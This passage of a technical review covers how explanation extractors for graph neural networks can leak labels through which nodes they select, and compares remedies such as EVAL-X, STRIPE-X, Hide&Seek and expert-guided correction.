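max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

where h is the required gap between the two losses. With h = 0.5 and both losses at 0.1, the penalty is 0.5. If the second classifier can only guess between two classes, its loss is 0.69 and the penalty is 0. In the red-and-blue example, selecting only the green node would leave all the evidence behind and incur a penalty of h.

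This remedy tends to produce large selections, because the extractor has to include everything that predicts the label, even redundant evidence and shortcuts. Azzolin and colleagues also doubt that it is enough for graphs, because DIR uses a similar mechanism and its selections still encoded the answer. The comparison is imperfect, because DIR's second classifier contributes to a joint prediction during training instead of competing with the extractor.

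Jethani and colleagues instead train a classifier separately on random selections, keeping each feature with a probability of one half. Because these selections do not depend on the label, the classifier cannot learn to infer the label from which features were selected. Their test, EVAL-X, uses this classifier to evaluate another model's explanations. Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the extractor to select features from which this classifier can predict the label.

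Azzolin and colleagues object that random deletions can change a graph's true label. Deleting two red nodes from a graph with three red and two blue nodes leaves a blue majority, but the training label is still "red". This does not necessarily invalidate the approach, since the classifier's task is to estimate the original label from a fragment. A bigger problem is that a deleted node leaves no trace. An image classifier's input shows which pixels are masked, but a GNN's input of one red and two blue nodes could be either a fragment or a complete graph.

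EVAL-X can also miss encoding in text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations built without any information about a model's inner workings, using only its predicted labels and statistics on which words occur with each label. On film reviews, EVAL-X predicted the label with 83.7% accuracy from ten words chosen this way, and accepted the explanation.

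*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, 2024) gives a general definition of encoding based on conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation encodes the label if knowing which elements were selected helps predict the label beyond what the elements' values reveal. An explanation that selects the green node fits this definition, because the node looks the same in every graph but its selection reveals the label. Puli proves that EVAL-X and two other scores do not reliably rank explanations without encoding above those with it, and proposes a score, STRIPE-X, that does. STRIPE-X needs a classifier trained on random selections, so the difficulty with deleted nodes applies to it too.

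There appears to be no remedy published since January 2026 that has prevented label encoding in a subgraph-selecting GNN. The closest is a method for tables, images and gene data by Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*. Older methods typically replace unselected features with zeros, and the classifier can learn to read the pattern of zeros. Hide&Seek mixes each feature with a random value instead:

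new value = m × original value + (1 − m) × random value

where m is the feature's score. If the random values were drawn from their true distribution given the selected features, the classifier could not distinguish them from real data, so there would be no pattern to read. That distribution is hard to model, so Hide&Seek draws each feature independently from its own overall distribution. Ellinson and colleagues found no encoding in their experiments, even with highly correlated features. They also raise the size penalty gradually, reaching a quarter of its final strength halfway through training, because a strong penalty early on can trap the model in a poor solution.

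Independent draws might not hide the extractor's choice in graphs. Suppose the extractor selects the green node and the method gives every other node a random colour from the dataset. The violet node would usually turn red or blue, and the classifier could detect from the missing violet node that the extractor had chosen green. Drawing from the true distribution would avoid this, because every real graph with a green node also has a violet one.

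In another approach, people correct a model's explanations. Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, have an expert mark which nodes a GNN should use, then penalise the GNN's sensitivity to the other nodes. When every training graph was marked, one GNN's accuracy on graphs without the shortcut rose from 53% to 74%, though results varied by about 21 points between runs. They warn that correcting an explanation may not help if the explanation does not capture what the model uses, and they leave tests on subgraph-selecting GNNs to future work. In the red-and-blue example, an expert who saw only the green node would not know that the model was already comparing the right colours.
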